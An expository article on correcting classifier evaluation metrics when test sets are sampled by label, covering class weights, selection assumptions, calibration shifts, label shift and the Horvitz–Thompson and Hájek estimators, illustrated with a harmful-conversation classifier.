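# Importance weighting for test sets sampled by label: assumptions, estimators and failure modes

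## Sampling by label and what an evaluation tries to estimate

Importance weighting is a method for learning about one population from examples drawn from a differently composed one. Each example counts for more or less depending on how likely it was to end up in the data. Survey statisticians have used the method since the middle of the twentieth century, and machine-learning researchers use it both to train models and to test them. One common use is testing classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into classes such as spam and not spam. People who build test sets often pick examples partly by class, usually because one class is rare. Some of the scores from such a test set misstate how well the classifier does in ordinary use.

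An evaluation tries to estimate how well a system performs on a *target population*, the full set of cases that somebody wants to know about. For a classifier that flags harmful conversations with a chatbot, the target population might be all of last month's conversations. Evaluators can rarely read every one, so they read some and label each as harmful or not. These labelled cases make up the *test set*. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, treat the full set of cases as a finite population, in the sense used in survey statistics. The classifier's score over the whole month is then a fixed number, and the estimate of it varies with which conversations the evaluators read.

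X denotes the features of a case (its text, length, language and any other recorded attributes), and Y denotes its label. The *selection indicator* S equals 1 if a case entered the test set and 0 if it did not. A case's *selection probability*, or propensity, is the chance that S = 1 given its label and possibly its features. The *class share*, or prevalence, is the fraction of a population that belongs to a class. Econometricians write Q for the share in the target population and H for the share in the sample, as Imbens (1992) does in *An Efficient Method of Moments Estimator for Discrete Choice Models*, and the two differ when people sample by label.

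### A classifier for harmful conversations

Suppose a chatbot handled 100,000 conversations last month, 2,000 of them harmful. An evaluator draws 500 at random from the harmful ones and 500 at random from the harmless ones, then runs the classifier on all 1,000.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations in the target population | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |
| Class share in the target population (Q) | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1 |
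| Conversations in the test set (S = 1) | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Class share in the test set (H) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Selection probability | 1/4 | 1/196 | |
| Flagged by the classifier, in the test set | 450 | 20 | 470 |
| Not flagged, in the test set | 50 | 480 | 530 |

*Recall* is the share of harmful conversations that the classifier flags, here 450/500 = 0.90. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless conversations that it flags, here 20/500 = 0.04. *Precision* is the share of flagged conversations that are harmful, here 450/470 = 0.957. Medical papers call recall *sensitivity* and use *specificity* for one minus the false positive rate.

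Precision in the month's actual traffic is far lower than the test set's 0.957, which a manager would take to mean that about 19 flags in 20 are right. Each harmless conversation in the test set stands for 196 in the population and each harmful one for only 4, so the 20 false alarms represent about 3,920. This particular problem doesn't affect recall or the false positive rate, because each involves only one class, whereas precision combines both classes in proportions the evaluator chose.

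The gap can be large for real detectors. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) tests one detector on three pools of data. Its precision averaged 0.955 across the two pools where positives made up 100% and 82% of cases, but was 0.183 in the third, where they made up 10.5%. That detector had a very high false positive rate, about 36%, and a better detector loses less precision. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) takes a spam filter's recall and false positive rate from a balanced test set and recomputes its precision for the case where only 5% of messages are spam. Precision is still 86.36%, so roughly one flag in seven is a false alarm. To reach that precision, a filter must flag fewer than one in a hundred legitimate messages. The classifier in the running example flags four in a hundred negatives, and its positives are rarer than spam is here.

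### Why test sets end up sampled by label

Evaluators usually sample by label because one class is rare. If the evaluator had drawn 1,000 conversations at random, only about 20 would have been harmful, and each extra miss would change the recall estimate by five percentage points. Using 500 harmful cases gives a much steadier estimate for the same labelling effort. Imbens gives the same reason for oversampling in economics and medicine, citing rare diseases as one example. In a case-control study, epidemiologists start with patients who have the disease and add a comparison group of people who don't, because a random sample of the public would contain hardly any patients.

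Sampling by label requires knowing the labels beforehand, but the evaluator is often paying to find them out. Sometimes the labels already exist and the expense lies elsewhere. Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues (2026), in *AMLworld-Compact*, tested large language models on detecting money laundering in a synthetic dataset with known labels. One of its test splits has 1,015,669 transactions, each of which needs its own prompt, and only 0.12% of them are illicit. They kept all 1,251 illicit transactions and sampled 2,502 benign ones, which cut the number of prompts by a factor of 271 and raised the illicit share to 33.3%. A program that flags every transaction has a precision of 33.3% on the small set and 0.123% on the full one. The seven language models had raw precision between 31.6% and 34.1%, which could be mistaken for modest skill but is about the same as flagging everything.

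In other settings, the cases are already grouped by label. Manski and Lerman (1977), in *The Estimation of Choice Probabilities from Choice Based Samples*, point out that a researcher studying how people commute can survey train passengers at the station and drivers at the parking lot, which often costs less than interviewing commuters at home. The label here is the chosen mode of transport, which the researcher knows from the place of the interview.

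Sampling by label can under-represent the rare class. In one setting of *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026), the labelled sample for calibrating a safety detector contains 1 in 100 of the available unsafe points but 1 in 2 of the safe ones, so unsafe points are under-represented by a factor of 50 relative to safe ones.

Often nobody designs the selection. Users mostly report conversations that upset them. A moderation team may archive only the cases that a reviewer confirmed as harmful, and someone may later add ordinary traffic to the archive to make a benchmark. Kawano and colleagues observe that in deployed systems, which interactions a human grades often depends on a complaint, a flag or a reviewer's attention. The evaluator then has a test set with no record of the selection probabilities.

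Kawano and colleagues also simulated the resulting error using PRISM, a dataset in which people rated every response they received from a language model, so the true averages are known. They sampled rejected responses about twice as often as the others, then estimated average satisfaction as though the sample were random. The estimates were moderately off, and the error persisted as the sample grew. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time. More labels reduce the random error but not the selection error, so a large sample of this kind can be more misleading than a small one.

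### Three kinds of selection

How an evaluator can correct a test set depends on what determined the selection variable S. *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias* (Zadrozny, 2004) classifies the cases by whether the probability of selection depends on X, Y, both or neither.

Under *completely random selection*, every conversation has the same chance of entering the test set, say 1 in 100, so the test set has about the same mix of conversations as the month's traffic. All three metrics are correct up to chance error without weights.

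Under *feature-dependent selection*, P(S = 1 | X, Y) = P(S = 1 | X). Reviewers might read long conversations more often than short ones, but among conversations with the same features, harmful and harmless ones are equally likely to be selected. A well-known example from medicine is verification bias, where doctors confirm the true diagnosis for only some patients. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* describes a hypothetical cancer screening programme with 500 patients. An imaging test gives 100 of them abnormal results; 75 of these have a biopsy, which finds disease in 50. Of the 400 with normal results, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds disease in 5. Among biopsied patients alone, the imaging test has a sensitivity of 91% (50/55) and a specificity of 58% (35/60). Scaling each group back up to its full size gives about 57% and 91%,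 provided that the biopsied patients resemble the others with the same imaging result. So when selection depends on a feature tied to the test's output, even recall and the false positive rate can be badly wrong.

Under *label-only selection*, P(S = 1 | X, Y) = P(S = 1 | Y), so S is independent of X given Y. Every case in a class has the same chance of entering the test set, whatever its features. The running example meets this condition by design. All 2,000 harmful conversations, blatant or subtle, had a 1/4 chance of selection. An archive of user reports probably does not meet it, since people are more likely to notice and report blatant cases.

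Selection can also depend on both label and features. AMLworld-Compact includes every illicit transaction, but a benign transaction's probability of inclusion depended on how suspicious existing models rated it. Such selection is harmless when the designers know every inclusion probability, as Nitarach and colleagues do, but it is a serious obstacle when nobody knows them.

Statisticians who work on missing data have their own names for these situations. They call completely random selection "missing completely at random" and selection that depends only on the features "missing at random", although the latter is not random in the everyday sense. Zadrozny reserves "not missing at random" for selection that depends on both features and label, and gives no such name to selection that depends only on the label. By the usual definition, label-only selection is also "not missing at random" whenever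 the labels of the unselected cases are unknown, because the chance that a label is missing then depends on the label itself.

### Origins of the idea

The basic result comes from survey sampling. In 1952 Horvitz and Thompson published an estimator for samples drawn from a finite population with unequal selection probabilities. It weights each sampled unit in inverse proportion to its probability of inclusion. De Waal and Scholtus (2023) explain in *Survey Sampling During the Last 50 Years* that this showed unequal probabilities still allow an unbiased estimate, as long as they are known and above zero. Hansen and Hurwitz had an analogous result for sampling with replacement in 1943. J.N.K. Rao (2005), in Statistics Canada's *Survey Methodology*, says that Narain found Horvitz and Thompson's estimator in 1951 and should share the credit. Econometricians met the label version of the problem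 in the 1970s, through transport surveys. Lerman and Manski (1976), in *Alternative Sampling Procedures for Calibrating Disaggregate Choice Models*, distinguished random samples, samples stratified by characteristics of the population, and choice-based samples, in which the researcher fixes in advance how many people who made each choice to include. Existing methods for fitting choice models worked for the first two, but choice-based samples needed a new estimator. Manski and Lerman developed one for the case where the population share of every choice is known. Imbens later treated choice-based, response-based and case-control sampling as a single problem.

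In machine learning, the topic was first studied as "sample selection bias", mostly in training. Zadrozny showed that some learning methods, including logistic regression, still converge on the right answer when selection depends only on features, because the relation between features and label is the same inside and outside the sample. Selection can still bias a measured error rate, which is meant to be an average over the whole population, because it changes the mix of cases being averaged. Zadrozny therefore argued that correcting for selection matters more in evaluation than in learning. She illustrated the correction with data on charitable donations, selecting people with higher incomes with probability 0.9 and those with lower incomes with probability 0.3. Over 1,000 simulated samples, the plain average consistently overstated the typical gift, while the weighted average centred on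 the true figure of 15.62, with slightly more variance.

That demonstration, like most of the machine-learning work that followed, assumed that selection is independent of the label given the features. Zadrozny thought this was the most important case in practice and left selection that depends only on the label to earlier methods for changed class shares. In *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008) first wrote the weight in a general form that allows selection to depend on the label, then restricted selection to depend on the features alone, remarking that this assumption is common. Kimura and Hino's (2024) review, *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, still defines sample selection bias in terms of selection given the features and treats changes in class shares separately, as "target shift".

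The assumption is convenient because, as Cortes and colleagues explain, features are visible for every case, selected or not. Anyone with unlabelled data can therefore estimate P(S = 1 | X) by comparing the sample with the full pool. This comparison does not work directly for P(S = 1 | Y), because nobody knows the labels of the cases left out. An evaluator who samples by label has to get the selection probabilities from another source, such as a record of the sampling rates or, as Manski and Lerman assumed, knowledge of the population shares.

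## The assumptions behind class weights, and which metrics need them

To correct a test set sampled by label, an evaluator gives every example in a class the same weight. In the running example, a harmless conversation counts 49 times as much as a harmful one. This ratio follows from Bayes' rule and two assumptions, and some metrics don't need it.

### Deriving the weight

Write π(y) for the selection probability of class y, so that π(1) = 1/4 for harmful conversations and π(0) = 1/196 for harmless ones. Whatever the selection mechanism, Bayes' rule gives the mix of cases inside the test set:

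P(x, y | S = 1) = P(x, y) · P(S = 1 | x, y) / P(S = 1)

The test set is drawn from the distribution on the left, but the evaluator wants to know about the target population, P(x, y). P(S = 1) is the fraction of all cases that entered the test set, here 1,000/100,000 = 0.01.

Under label-only selection, π(y) can take the place of P(S = 1 | x, y):

P(x, y | S = 1) = P(x, y) · π(y) / P(S = 1)

Getting back to the population then takes a division by π(y). Positivity, the assumption that π(y) is above zero, is what permits the division:

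P(x, y) = P(x, y | S = 1) · P(S = 1) / π(y)

The last factor, P(S = 1)/π(y), is the weight. It equals 0.01 × 4 = 0.04 for a harmful conversation and 0.01 × 196 = 1.96 for a harmless one. Cortes and colleagues prove that the expected value of an average weighted this way is the population average. This holds because a case appears in the sample with probability P(x, y) · π(y)/P(S = 1), and multiplying by the weight leaves P(x, y). Since P(S = 1) is the same for all examples, it cancels in any metric that divides by the total weight, so the evaluator can use 1/π(y) instead, which is 4 for harmful conversations and 196 for harmless ones.

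There is a second way to write the same weight. Summing the label-only equation over x gives the class shares in the test set, H(y) = Q(y) · π(y)/P(S = 1), and rearranging gives

P(S = 1) / π(y) = Q(y) / H(y)

This form gives the same weights, 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 and 0.98/0.5 = 1.96. *Bayesian Sampling Bias Correction* (Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues, 2020) uses it to train models that grade lung nodules, and *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) uses it to evaluate clinical models. This form suits an evaluator who knows how common each class is but has no record of the sampling rates.

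### What the two assumptions require

An evaluator who draws at random within each class satisfies label-only selection. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets the same condition for rebalancing a training set. Changing the number of negative examples must not change the distribution of examples within that class. Elkan warns that a non-random rule for dropping examples can introduce bias if it correlates with some property of the examples. For example, Le Folgoc and colleagues describe clinicians who assemble a balanced dataset by hand and discard cases that seem trivial or ambiguous. Class weights would correct the class balance in that dataset, but they couldn't restore the discarded cases.

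Under label-only selection, positivity requires only that both classes have some chance of entering the test set. When selection also depends on features, every kind of case needs some chance of entering. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline, 2021) gives the example of a heart-failure dataset that includes only men. Weighting cannot make it resemble the general population because it contains no women to weight up. An archive of chatbot conversations with nothing in Thai has the same problem. Positivity can still hold when a particular draw misses a group through ordinary sampling error. If 4 of the 2,000 harmful conversations are in Thai, a random draw of 500 will miss all 4 about 32% of the time.

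Label-only selection is a stronger assumption than evaluating one model requires. A classifier's metrics depend on a case only through its label and its score f(X), so the derivation also works with f(x) in place of x, and S need only be independent of f(X) given Y. For recall at a fixed threshold, S need only be independent of whether the classifier flags the case, given Y.

Suppose that half of the harmful conversations are in English and that the test set samples these at three times the rate of the others. A classifier that catches 90% of harmful conversations in every language has a measured recall of 0.90, which is correct. Another classifier catches 98% in English and 82% elsewhere. Its true recall is also 0.90, but its measured recall is 0.94 because three quarters of the harmful examples in the test set are in English. Since the bias depends on the model, a benchmark meant for many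 models, including future ones, needs something close to full label-only selection.

### Why the test set alone cannot supply the weights

Both assumptions can hold while the weights remain unknown. From the labelled examples an evaluator can learn the class shares H(y), which are proportional to the product Q(y) · π(y). The examples contain no information about how that product splits into its two factors. An even split between harmful and harmless could come from a rare class and heavy oversampling, or from a common class and no oversampling. For a classifier with a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.04, the possibilities look like this:

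| Harmful share in the population (Q) | Ratio of sampling rates, π(1)/π(0) | Harmful share in the test set (H) | Precision in the population |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.957 |
| 0.02 | 49 | 0.5 | 0.315 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 0.5 | 0.022 |

All three situations produce test sets that look alike, so even an unlimited amount of this data would not determine precision. Statisticians say that such a quantity is not *identified*.

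An evaluator can get the class weights from the sampling rates, the class shares in the population, or an unlabelled sample of the population. If selection depends only on the label, the unlabelled sample is enough to estimate the class shares. With two classes, the evaluator needs only one number, because the weights affect metrics such as precision only through their ratio. For example, someone who knows that harmful conversations were 49 times as likely as harmless ones to enter the test set can compute precision without knowing either sampling rate.

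Le Folgoc and colleagues assume that the population share is known, for instance from the prevalence of a disease. Dockès and colleagues remark that a few examples are often enough to estimate the distribution of a label, which is typically a single binary value. A few examples are less likely to be enough for a rare class. Even a random sample of 1,000 conversations would estimate the share of 0.02 with a standard error of about 0.0044, more than a fifth of its value.

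An outside fact of this kind determines the weights, but it is not evidence that selection depended only on the label. The labelled examples are not evidence for this either, because they contain no information about the cases left out. The evaluator has to argue for the assumption based on how the test set was put together.

### Metrics that stay correct

Recall and the false positive rate each use examples from only one class, where all examples have the same weight, so the weight cancels. Metrics computed only from these two rates, such as balanced accuracy (the mean of recall and specificity), don't need class weights either.

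*AUROC*, the area under the ROC curve, also needs no class weights when selection depends only on the label. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold varies, and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. *Surrogate-guided sampling designs for classification of rare outcomes* (2019) gives a weighted version, which weights each positive-negative pair by 1/(π_i · π_j) and computes the weighted share of pairs in which the positive case scores higher. Under label-only selection, every pair has the same weight (4 × 196 = 784 in the running example), so the weighted and unweighted figures are identical. In the designs that paper studies, the chance of selection depends on a surrogate, a recorded variable that stands in for the unlabelled outcome. The weights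 then differ from pair to pair, and the unweighted AUROC is typically biased.

AUROC is stable partly because it uses only the order of the scores and ignores their values. Flores and colleagues studied predictions of in-hospital death for patients in a public dataset. AUROC was noticeably higher for African American patients than for Caucasian patients, yet the predicted probabilities were badly miscalibrated for African American patients and almost perfectly calibrated for Caucasian patients. The sample was too small for them to generalise from, but the example shows that a model can rank patients well while its probabilities are wrong.

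### Metrics that change with the class shares

Precision depends directly on the class share:

precision = Q · recall / (Q · recall + (1 − Q) · false positive rate)

On an unweighted test set, H takes the place of Q. *F1*, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, has the same problem. Accuracy, the share of all cases that the classifier gets right, is an average of recall and specificity weighted by the class shares. *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* shows that accuracy rises with prevalence if recall exceeds specificity, falls if specificity exceeds recall, and stays constant if they are equal. An oversampled test set can therefore make accuracy look better or worse than it is.

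Such errors can also change which of two models looks better. The table compares the classifier from the running example with a stricter one that flags fewer conversations of both kinds.

| | Classifier, test set | Classifier, target population | Stricter rival, test set | Stricter rival, target population |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| False positive rate | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
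| Precision | 0.957 | 0.315 | 0.986 | 0.588 |
| Accuracy | 0.930 | 0.959 | 0.845 | 0.984 |
| F1 | 0.928 | 0.466 | 0.819 | 0.639 |

The original classifier has higher accuracy and F1 than the other model on the test set, but lower accuracy and F1 in the target population. Test-set precision is far from the population value for both models, but it still ranks them correctly because the ranking depends only on each model's ratio of false positive rate to recall.

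*LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) reports a related problem in a diabetes dataset where positives were more common in the test population than in the source population. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, a new method seemed to beat the baseline by 0.089 in F1, with a confidence interval well above zero, but AUROC showed no change. The F1 advantage disappeared once the baseline's threshold was also chosen on the source data.

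A correctly weighted metric may still be a poor measure of performance. The classifier's accuracy of 0.959 in the target population is lower than the 0.98 that a program would get by flagging nothing. One network that Le Folgoc and colleagues trained for an assumed malignancy rate of 1 in 1,000 had a prevalence-weighted accuracy of 0.9989 and a balanced accuracy of 0.5. A program that called every nodule benign would score about the same on both metrics.

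*AUPRC*, the area under the curve of precision against recall, changes because precision changes at every threshold. The *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (coded 0 or 1), changes for the same reason as accuracy, because it averages over all cases and the class shares determine how much each class contributes. For example, in the target population, a forecast that assigns a probability of 0.02 to every conversation scores 0.0196, and one that assigns 0.5 to every conversation scores 0.25. Lower scores are better, so the first forecast is much better there. On the balanced test set, the first scores 0.4804 and the second still scores 0.25, so the ranking reverses.

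### Calibration and the log-odds shift

A model is *calibrated* if, among the cases to which it gives a probability p, a fraction p turn out to be positive. Label-only selection distorts calibration in an exact and simple way. Dividing the label-only equation for y = 1 by the one for y = 0 gives

P(Y = 1 | x, S = 1) / P(Y = 0 | x, S = 1) = [P(Y = 1 | x) / P(Y = 0 | x)] · π(1)/π(0)

Selection multiplies the odds of every case by the same constant. On the scale of log-odds it adds log(π(1)/π(0)), whatever the features.

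In the running example, the constant is log 49, about 3.89. A conversation with a true probability of 0.10 has odds of 1 to 9, which become 49 to 9 in the sample, a probability of 0.845. A true probability of 0.02 becomes 0.5, and 0.5 becomes 0.98. A model that is perfectly calibrated on real traffic would therefore appear to underestimate risk drastically on this test set, and recalibrating it to fit the test set would make it overstate the risk in real traffic. Any model calibrated on the balanced sample has the same problem until someone subtracts log 49 from its log-odds.

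Elkan proved an equivalent rule for converting a probability from one base rate to another, assuming that the distribution of examples within each class stays the same. An evaluator who doesn't know the ratio of sampling rates can estimate the shift from data instead. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) uses a small labelled pilot sample from the target population and chooses the shift that makes the average corrected score equal the share of positives in the pilot. This requires waiting for outcomes, which takes a long time for an endpoint such as two-year event status.

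A single constant is enough only if the ratio of the two classes' selection probabilities is the same for all x. In a case-control design whose sampling fractions also vary with the patient's estimated risk, the ratio can differ between risk groups. *Risk-matched case-control sampling and semiparametric weight calibration for efficient biomarker assessment* (2026) therefore uses stratum-specific offsets to account for the case-control odds that the sampling induces. When selection depends only on the features, the ratio is 1 everywhere and its logarithm is 0, so calibration at each x is unaffected, although recall and AUROC can be badly off.

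Because of the shift, an evaluator also has to decide which accuracy to measure. Weighted accuracy at the model's existing threshold describes the model as it runs now. Flores and colleagues define "prior-adjusted maximum accuracy", which applies the class weights and also shifts the scores to the target class share before applying the threshold. It estimates how accurate the model would be after adjustment for its new setting. The two can differ a lot for a model trained on balanced data.

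### A simulation with five selection rules

In *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022) compared feature-dependent and label-only selection in a simulation. Each dataset had 10,000 cases with two uniformly distributed features, and the probability of a positive label was a logistic function of their sum. The model under test was that same function, so it was perfectly calibrated but still made errors because the labels were partly random.

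Five rules determined which labels the evaluator could see. Under the first, each label had a 50% chance of being visible. The next two depended on features, with one favouring hard cases near the model's decision boundary and the other favouring easy cases far from it. The last two depended only on the label, so that labels from one class were always visible and each label from the other had a 50% chance. The table gives the unweighted results.

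| Metric | Full population | Random half | Hard cases favoured | Easy cases favoured | Negatives favoured | Positives favoured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Specificity | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Precision | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Accuracy | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| AUROC | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
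| AUPRC | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

When selection depended on the label, only precision and AUPRC changed. The precision formula closely predicts the change in precision. Halving the positives in a balanced population lowers their share to one third, which gives a precision of 0.60, and halving the negatives gives 0.857. Corbin and colleagues point out that accuracy stayed the same only because recall and specificity happened to be equal at the threshold of 0.5.

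The calibration plots showed the opposite pattern, staying accurate under feature-dependent selection. The perfectly calibrated model seemed to overestimate risk when negatives were favoured and to underestimate it when positives were. The constant here is log 2 in either direction, so a true probability of 0.5 appears as 0.33 in the first case and 0.67 in the second.

Weighting each visible case by the inverse of its selection probability restored all six metrics to their full-population values under every rule and corrected the calibration plots. This confirms the algebra, but under easy conditions. The researchers had set the selection probabilities themselves, as they stress, whereas practitioners usually have to estimate them. The label-dependent rates also differed by a factor of only 2, compared with 49 in the running example.

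Corbin and colleagues also say that precision and AUPRC remain stable relative to their baseline, the share of positives, but their own figures don't really support this. Precision is about 1.8 times the share of positives when sampling favours negatives, 1.5 times in the full population and 1.3 times when sampling favours positives, so dividing by that share is not a substitute for weighting.

### Sampling by label and changes of prevalence in nature

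In machine learning, *label shift* means that two populations differ in class shares but have the same distribution of features within each class. Random sampling within classes creates label shift by design. Dockès and colleagues draw it as a graph, X ← Y → S, in which the label Y affects selection S and the features X have no separate influence on selection. They note that case-control studies and deliberate rebalancing both create label shift.

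If the share of harmful conversations in the world changes, for example by doubling from one month to the next, an evaluator may want to reuse the old test set with a new value of Q. This works only if the harmful conversations are still the same kind as before, and the harmless ones are too.

Webb and Ting (2005), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, argued that a model's error rates within each class generally shouldn't be expected to stay fixed when the class shares change. They discuss a golfer who plays only on days that are both pleasant and free of commitments. Suppose that the two conditions are independent, that each holds on half of all days, and that a model predicts golf on every pleasant day. The golfer plays on 25% of days, and the model's false positive rate is 1/3. Now let the share of playing days rise to 40%. The new false positive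 rate depends on how the share rose. If 80% of days are now free, the rate falls to 1/6. If 80% of days are now pleasant, it rises to 2/3. If a researcher instead reaches 40% by sampling more playing days from the original records, it stays at 1/3.

*A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis* (Fawcett and Flach, 2005) accepts the point for problems like golf, where the features cause the label, but argues that in many other problems the label causes the features. An infection, for example, causes fever and coughing. More people are infected during an epidemic, but unless the organism mutates, an infected person has the same symptoms as before, so the true and false positive rates of a diagnostic rule stay the same. The paper's other example is a production line for fluorescent tubes, where an ageing heating element produces more defective coatings that look the same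 as earlier defects.

*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) gives a general reason for the asymmetry. It assumes that the mechanism turning a cause into its effect is independent of how common the various causes are. For example, there is no reason for the shapes people produce when they intend to write a 7 to change if they start writing more 7s. When the label is the cause, P(X | Y) is the mechanism and stays fixed while P(Y) varies. When the features are the cause, a change in P(Y) must come from a change in either P(X) or the mechanism, P(Y | X), and the analyst first has to find out which. The paper lists the assumption needed for that case as "not clear". The independence principle is itself a plausible assumption about natural mechanisms, not a theorem.

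Even when the label is the cause, the rates can change if a class contains subgroups that grow at different speeds. Fawcett and Flach concede this for mobile-phone fraud, where there may be several kinds of fraudster with different calling habits. Webb and Ting give such subclasses as one of their two reasons for caution.

Medicine has the most data on how often prevalence and error rates change together. *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Murad, Lin and colleagues, 2023) analysed 6,909 studies of diagnostic tests. It excluded case-control studies, whose design distorts the prevalence, so its results concern naturally occurring differences. In the quarter of studies with the highest prevalence in each meta-analysis, the odds of correctly identifying a sick patient were 1.47 times those in the lowest quarter, and the odds of correctly clearing a healthy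 one were 0.47 times those in the lowest quarter. If the same odds ratios applied to the classifier in the running example, its recall would rise from 0.90 to 0.93 and its false positive rate from 4% to about 8%.

Murad and colleagues think a "spectrum effect" explains part of the association. Where a disease is common, the patients may also be sicker, and tests detect severe cases more easily. They also mention other possible explanations, such as errors in the reference diagnosis. The association doesn't prove that prevalence itself changes how a test performs, but it is a good reason to check error rates before applying them to a population with a very different prevalence.

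For text, the causal direction can depend on what the label means. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) treats sentiment as a cause of the words in a review, because the writer has a feeling and then expresses it. A harm label could work the same way if it records what the user was trying to do. If it instead records a reviewer's verdict on the text under a written policy, the text comes first, and the argument from stable mechanisms gives no reason to expect the features within each class to stay the same. The causal direction doesn't affect the correction for sampling by label within the month the test set was drawn from, since random sampling within classes leaves the distribution of features in each class unchanged.

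Suppose harmful conversations double to 4,000 the following month, the extra 2,000 all follow a new scam script, and the classifier catches only 40% of those 2,000. An evaluator who reweights the old test set to the new class share will still report a recall of 0.90, although the true recall is 0.65.

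## Computing weighted metrics when class shares or sampling rates are known

An evaluator who knows the sampling rates or the class shares can correct a test set's metrics in a spreadsheet by giving each example its weight and using sums of weights instead of counts in the usual formulas. Mistakes are more likely earlier, when the evaluator chooses a population and looks up the rates.

### From test set to weighted confusion matrix

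The first step is to define the target population, including what counts as one case. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content breaking a policy. This differs from the share of items that break the policy, because some items get far more views than others. In the running example, a case is a conversation, but a company that cares about how many people encounter harmful content would count users instead.

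Both classes have to come from that population. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, warn against comparing liver cancer patients from the local hospital with a random sample of people without liver cancer. The patients also sought care and had the right tests, and no class weight removes that difference. One remedy King and Zeng suggest is to draw the comparison group from people who had the same test and turned out to be healthy.

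Next the evaluator needs sampling rates or class shares. The sampling code can store the rates when it draws the sample. Shares usually come from somewhere else. *Choice-based sampling and WESML weights*, a guide to the choice-modeling software package choicer, recommends recording their source, the population and period they describe, and how their categories match those in the sample. With harmful conversations, an evaluator could easily make the mistake of using a share from last year or from a team with a broader definition of harm.

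The weight is then 1/π(y) or Q(y)/H(y). With weights of the form 1/π(y), the weights in each class should add up to the size of that class in the population. Here 500 × 4 = 2,000 and 500 × 196 = 98,000, as they should. The evaluator now fills in a confusion matrix, the table of predictions against labels, with sums of weights:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 450 × 4 = 1,800 | 20 × 196 = 3,920 | 5,720 |
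| Not flagged | 50 × 4 = 200 | 480 × 196 = 94,080 | 94,280 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

Precision is 1,800/5,720 = 0.315, compared with 0.957 on the raw test set, and accuracy is (1,800 + 94,080)/100,000 = 0.959, compared with 0.930. The matrix also gives two rates that a moderation team needs and that are badly off in the raw counts. The classifier flags about 5.7% of traffic, compared with 47% of the test set. Of the conversations it does not flag, 0.2% are harmful, compared with 9.4% in the test set.

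### The Horvitz–Thompson and Hájek estimators

Any metric that averages something over the population can take two forms. Let zᵢ be the quantity to average, for instance 1 if the classifier is right about case i and 0 if it is wrong, and let πᵢ be the selection probability of that case. Both sums run over the test set:

Horvitz–Thompson: (1/N) · Σ zᵢ/πᵢ

Hájek: Σ (zᵢ/πᵢ) / Σ (1/πᵢ)

The Horvitz–Thompson estimator divides by the known population size N, and the Hájek estimator divides by the total of the weights, which is an estimate of N. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues, 2026) notes that the two estimators coincide when the weights add up to N. This holds in the running example because the evaluator drew exactly 500 conversations from each class.

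The Horvitz–Thompson and Hájek estimates differ when the number of sampled cases is random. Suppose the evaluator samples from live traffic, keeping each harmful conversation with probability 1/4 and each harmless one with probability 1/196, and ends up with 500 harmful and 530 harmless. The weights now add up to 105,880. A classifier that got every case right would have a Horvitz–Thompson accuracy of 1.059, which is impossible, and a Hájek accuracy of 1. *Worth Weighting?* (2017) explains that the Horvitz–Thompson estimator is so variable because it doesn't control for the realised sample size. The Hájek estimator has a small bias, which shrinks in proportion to one over the expected sample size, but its overall error is often smaller. Zhao (2026), in *Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference*, shows that the Hájek estimator and several others amount to the Horvitz–Thompson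 estimator with part of its randomness cancelled out.

*Approximate Design-Based Intervals for Downsampled Cross-Sectional Market Aggregates* (2026) compared the Horvitz–Thompson and Hájek estimators on financial market data, where the population total was available. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator had roughly twice the mean absolute error of the Hájek estimator, but its confidence intervals were more reliable.

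The Hájek estimator is sometimes less precise than the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. When the evaluator of live traffic estimates the harmful share itself, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate varies only with the number of harmful conversations sampled, and its standard error is about 3.9% of the true share. The Hájek estimate also varies with the number of harmless conversations sampled, which raises the standard error to about 5.8%.

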